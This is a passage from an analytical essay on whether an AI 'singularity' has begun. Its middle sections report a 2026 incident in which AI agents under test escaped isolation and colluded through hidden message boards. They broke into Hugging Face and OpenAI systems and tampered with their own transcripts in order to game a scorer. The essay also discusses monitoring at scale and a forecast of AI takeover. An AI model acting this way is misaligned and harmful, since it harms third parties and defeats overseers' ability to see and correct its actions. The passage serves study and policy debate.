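In a less favorable outside test in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, but they show the same gap between carrying out research and knowing what makes it worth publishing. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. It did not claim to have built an independent researcher.

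Anthropic answers the objection about judgement by arguing that brilliant ideas are rare in AI. Between such ideas, people make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. Anthropic adds that even if Claude never learns to choose questions well, each person can direct far more work than before. This is a reasonable argument for continued acceleration. But if the number of good human decisions limits progress, giving each researcher more agents will eventually help very little.

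In May, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, published in February, on the risks of automating AI research. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its case. METR thought a staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. Company surveys may therefore understate the danger as well as exaggerate it, and Anthropic's low estimate of how much AI speeds up its own work deserves as much scrutiny as its high ones.

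### Judging the three meanings

The claim is right if it means only that AI is advancing faster than it used to. According to Anthropic, the length of task that leading models can complete used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, also rises faster than it did before 2024, but since late 2024 it has risen fairly steadily, by about 14 to 16 points a year. The timing suggests that AI did not start the speed-up, because Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code until early 2025. More money and computing power are more likely explanations.

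Accelerating change in AI is also much narrower than the transformation Kurzweil described. Clark and Favaro expect the slowest parts of the world to limit how quickly most people experience change, even if a laboratory runs as fast as its computers allow. Elections, for example, would not happen any sooner. If "the singularity" meant any period of faster progress, the term would also cover the Industrial Revolution.

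The intelligence explosion has begun only in the weak sense that AI now helps people build better AI. Nobody has shown the stronger claim, that each improvement leads to enough further improvement to keep the process growing. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. Evidence from Anthropic supports this conclusion, since its models still depended on people for direction and had not doubled the overall pace of research.

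The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that the loop will sustain itself soon. He accepts that programs can already improve parts of their own learning machinery. One of his examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But he compares this to research on the origin of life, where chemists can make many components of a cell but can't get them to work together as a living thing. He also asks how a system that improves by reducing a measurable error could come up with calculus or the theory of evolution, when no one could have specified the error in advance.

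The comparison with chemistry focuses on the right problem, which is whether the parts can keep one another going. It is less discouraging than Klainerman thinks. AI developers already have a complete, working loop that includes people, and they can replace the human steps one at a time, whereas chemists have no half-living cell to start from. His question about calculus is harder to answer, but it matters only if AI needs a comparable discovery to keep improving, and nobody knows whether it does.

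The claim that the singularity has begun is weakest if the singularity means a limit to prediction. Altman predicted in 2025 that systems capable of novel insights would probably arrive in 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated results on ten mathematical problems that had been open for at least a decade, with computer-checked proofs. His forecast was good, which counts against the claim that we had already passed the event horizon when he made it.

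Bostrom's point of no return is a different claim, which depends on control. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, argued that the July hack did not show that the machines were independent, because the models were pursuing a task people had set and OpenAI could shut them down. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, blamed the hack on bad configuration. Both explanations are reasonable, but a working off switch protects people only if they know they need it, and OpenAI took days to identify its own agent.

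Anthropic's figures show how hard it could become for people to notice what AI is doing. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, only about 50 of which reached people. This may be a sensible use of human attention, but it means that people rely on AI to know what AI is doing, and they could lose control of the process even without runaway improvement.

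### What would show that a runaway had started

In a runaway, each improvement shortens the wait for the next, even without extra chips or staff. One large speed-up would not be enough, because the pace of research might then stay at the new level.

Suppose a company kept both constant and recorded how long its AI software took to double in efficiency. Three successive doublings might take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months if the exponent in the growth equation were 1.2, or 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months if it were 0.8. These patterns are easy to tell apart, but the company would need more than two and a half years to see all three doublings. If AI had already made each doubling much quicker, the answer and the consequences would both come sooner.

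Companies keep buying chips, so researchers would have to work out how much progress the extra computing power had caused. A company could test a new model's effect directly by giving similar teams the same chips and projects, but letting one team use the newest model and the other only its predecessor. If each new model sped up whole projects by more than the previous one had, that would be a serious warning. Researchers would still have to check whether the gains were growing faster than the work was getting harder.

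In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose other signs, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. If AI replaces researchers, companies should spend less on salaries relative to computers, much as Nordhaus expected capital's share to rise in the whole economy. This measure would be ambiguous on its own, because the share also rises when a company buys more chips for its human researchers. Chan and colleagues also ask whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety work, and whether human oversight can keep up. Anthropic's disclosures give a partial answer for one company. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, though some safety research needs people more than computers.

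In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. The center considers the existing evidence insufficient and notes that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

Access to a company's records only partly solves this problem. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it unusually extensive access. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain which reading was right. If a runaway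 did begin inside a company, the people there might not recognize it at first, and outsiders would have even less evidence.

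## The AI incidents of 2026 and the calls to halt or slow superintelligence

For more than a week in July 2026, OpenAI did not know that AI agents it was testing had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The breach is the most detailed evidence so far about the fourth step of the singularity argument, escape from human control, and it happened without an intelligence explosion. It also gave new urgency to proposals to slow or ban the development of superintelligence.

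### The breach of Hugging Face

An AI agent runs a language model in a loop so that it can work through a long task and use tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems, to test how well its agents could attack software. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, but an internal research model caused most of the trouble. The company had loosened the safeguards that normally block hacking because it wanted to see everything the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

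OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving files for one another in a shared system for installing software, and this grew into a message board. They also found a way onto the internet. One OpenAI team noticed signs of both in late May, but the people who dealt with a resulting crash in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. They rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had built another message board.

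The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and spread through them over the next two days. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Meanwhile the agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July, and a day later it knew that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

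METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts from the week of the attack on Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

The known damage was small. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reports that the intruder accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

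### What the agents were trying to do

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early news reports said the agents had wanted to steal the answers, but METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answer to any problem. After reading about the test online, however, the agents expected the scorer to check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

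AI researchers call this kind of cheating "reward hacking". Training rewards a model for getting a high score, and the model learns to get one in ways its developers never intended. The agents also rarely gave up. The 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the problems discussed on the message board.

The agents' behaviour gives some support to Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, that very different goals lead to similar subgoals. OpenAI had set them hacking problems, and some collected credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. Some put the group ahead of their own tasks. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes agents that volunteered for risky experiments and whose own runs ended early as a result. Ajeya Cotra was one of the METR investigators, but the article gives her personal view.

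Training may explain the cooperation better than any general logic of goals does. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it thinks this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. A company that trained its models differently might see much less cooperation.

The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. This falls short of the treacherous turn Bostrom imagined, because the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and wrote down their plans in reasoning that people could read later. But people relied on the same transcripts, so the deception could have misled them too.

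### Whether people lost control

The agents acted outside human direction, and for days nobody corrected them because people didn't know what was happening. Once OpenAI understood, it regained control and could stop the tests and lock the research model away.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the rest of the path. The breach shows that isolation and monitoring can fail, but it provides little evidence about whether people could recover from a much larger failure. It also didn't require superintelligence. OpenAI's agents were helped by their numbers and by lax monitoring, not by the speed of Vinge's imaginary prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than his captors.

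There was no runaway improvement either. Riemer and Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), point out that the research model was the same after the attack as before it, because a model's internal settings are fixed once training ends. They conclude that it learned nothing. This is true of the model, but the agents learned as a group, since each could read what others had posted, and some of their projects outlasted the agents that started them. Their notes made them better at this attack, but to start an intelligence explosion they would have had to become better at building new models.

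Cotra drew the most alarming conclusion. She wrote that the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with a typical case of reward hacking six months earlier, in which one agent edited a test so that it would pass. She thought that within six months agents could probably keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The hidden agents might then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as the company handed them more of its work. By the time they controlled the company, governments and armies might depend on its systems.

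The 50% figure is an impression, and there is no scale for measuring it. The later stages of Cotra's scenario also need agents that plan over months to escape human notice, which these agents didn't do. But the first stage is a real forecast, and its six-month window ends at the end of February 2027. Cotra also admits that she badly misjudged the incident before she saw the transcripts, because she assumed that only a few agents were involved. If someone who studies these risks professionally could underestimate it that much, outsiders should be cautious about dismissing the next incident based on a press release.

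### Bad security or bad goals

Riemer and Peter blame the breach on "a gross failure of security governance". They object to saying that the agents went rogue, because this makes the technology sound impressive and excuses OpenAI's engineering. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, similarly told Scientific American that someone asked the system to do something and it did it by cheating.

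There is plenty of evidence of bad security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised to learn that OpenAI had not previously monitored an agent's actions as a whole sequence. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought OpenAI should have found a way to disconnect the test from the rest of the world.

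But the agents went beyond their instructions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Some agents recognized this. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against solving its problem. A second hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

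CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not behave as their developers intended) as of security. This seems right, because a properly disconnected computer would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face but would not have stopped them from trying to cheat. Companies also want to sell agents that can use the internet, so they can't disconnect every computer. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security.

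The disagreement affects what governments should do. If bad security was the whole problem, governments could set security standards and make companies pay for the harm they cause. Luuk recommends limiting what AI systems are allowed to do and know, rather than how intelligent they are. That would also avoid the difficulty of defining superintelligence. But OpenAI had already limited what its agents could do, and the agents gave themselves more access by finding flaws in the software. Such limits may become harder to enforce as agents get better at hacking, so governments that followed Luuk's recommendation would still have to consider how capable the systems are.

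### What the campaigners and companies proposed

In October 2025, nine months before the breach, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both wide agreement among scientists that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

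The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 names. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, says the statement is a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Like the treaty Annas and colleagues proposed against altering the human species, it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. But the signatories don't specify how many scientists make a consensus or how anyone would measure public support, so a government that wanted the prohibition to last forever could always say the conditions had not been met.

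*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, is much more cautious. Its 1,224 signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories are particularly worried that AI systems will design their successors faster than people can understand or control them.

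The letter's signatories want to create a way to slow AI development without yet agreeing on when to use it, and they do not ask anyone to slow down now. This helps explain how so many employees of rival companies could sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, endorses the request as a way to prepare for future coordination.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

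On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On the same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. An auditor could find dangerous practices before a company would admit to them, but the accord falls far short of the prohibition that Hinton and Bengio wanted.

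In October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Outside evaluators still depend on what a company lets them publish, as METR's November report on Anthropic showed.

### Rivals and inspectors

Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies met the objection that somebody else would develop them, and campaigners against superintelligence face the same objection. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Many Americans similarly fear that a pause would give China the lead.

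Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the participants think winning would be. Like the governments in Vinge's race, a company that expected to lose control of superintelligence would gain nothing by building it first, and would gladly stop if it knew its rival had stopped too. So the more seriously people take the danger, the easier it should be for them to reach an agreement, as long as each side can check what the other is doing.

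Companies have shown that they can slow down a little on their own. OpenAI, for example, delayed its most advanced training runs after the breach. But a company gives up much less by pausing briefly to repair its own security than by abandoning a technology while its rivals keep working on it.

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that attempts to control AI are futile and that governments should concentrate on defence. He thinks regulation would have to be global, which looks impossible, and that the companies' money will weaken even national rules. The breach gives his case for defence some support, since Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI knew about it. However, the agents had already got in by then. Defence is enough when the victim can recover, but it would be inadequate against an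 attack that nobody survives.

Some experts would like an agreement modelled on nuclear arms control, with inspections. Inspectors could probably find the enormous data centres that train leading models, but would have more trouble finding out what the computers inside are doing. They also couldn't test a model for superintelligence before it existed, so a treaty would have to limit something they can measure in advance, such as the computing power used in training. As software improved, any such limit would gradually become too generous. Inspectors also couldn't always rely on a company's honest answers, because its managers may not know what its models are doing. In the July breach, for example, OpenAI's managers did not know what their own agents were doing.

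### Lost benefits and interested parties

A prohibition would also delay whatever good superintelligence might do. The signatories reply that people can have most of those benefits without superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, says people want AI tools for science and medicine, not machines designed to replace them. But the same language model can explain a diagnosis and attack a server, so the line between a tool and a dangerous general system is about as hard to draw as the one between treatment and enhancement.

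Whether delaying superintelligence would save lives on balance depends heavily on guesswork. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths. If the delay also reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 83 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. This rough comparison favors delay, but small changes to either guess would reverse it. Counting future generations would greatly strengthen the case for delay.

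A different objection is that talk of superintelligence serves the companies building AI, as James O'Sullivan, a digital humanities scholar, argued in the magazine Noema in December 2025. Warnings that a product might end the world could appeal to investors by making it sound powerful. Established companies can also afford to comply with regulations that would ruin a small competitor, and politicians worried about extinction may give less attention to surveillance or lost jobs.

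The objection fits the White House accord fairly well, since the companies got credit for responsibility and accepted no legal duty. It also fits Altman, who called the singularity "hugely positive" on 25 July and spoke of the "need" to slow down four days later. It fits the *Statement on Superintelligence* badly, because a prohibition would stop the companies from building what they most want to sell. It also doesn't explain Gary Marcus's position in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. Marcus ridicules the idea that the singularity has arrived, yet he wants the industry to slow down or pause until it has improved its safety. He thinks that will happen only if companies are liable for the harm they cause, which would hardly benefit them.

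Even where the companies do benefit, their motives don't show whether the danger is real. They are a good reason to prefer evidence from outsiders, such as the METR and Redwood investigation, and to distrust rules that leave a company to judge itself. OpenAI had promised that if a model's abilities became "critical", the highest level on its own risk scale, it would pause development until it had better controls. In September it rated a new model, Astra, as critical for hacking and released it with restrictions. That may have been consistent with the promise, but OpenAI itself decided whether its controls were good enough.

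### What the public thinks

Alongside its statement, the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults from September and October 2025. In it, 64% said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation of AI, and only 5% favoured the existing, largely unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because his 95% includes everyone who did not choose the status quo, even people who were unsure.

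The institute also had an obvious interest in the result, but another pollster, Gallup, found something similar. In spring 2025 it asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. 80% chose to keep the rules. Gallup did not ask about superintelligence or a prohibition, and people can want safety rules without wanting either superintelligence or a ban on it. Both polls came before the breach, and neither supports Torres's claim about nearly everyone in the world.

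We can't infer people's views on human enhancement from their views on AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults about enhancement in November 2021. It asked about computer chips that would let people process information much faster and more accurately, and 56% thought widespread use would be bad for society, while 13% thought it would be good. Respondents were evenly divided over editing babies' genes to reduce the risk of serious disease, with 30% on each side and most of the rest unsure.
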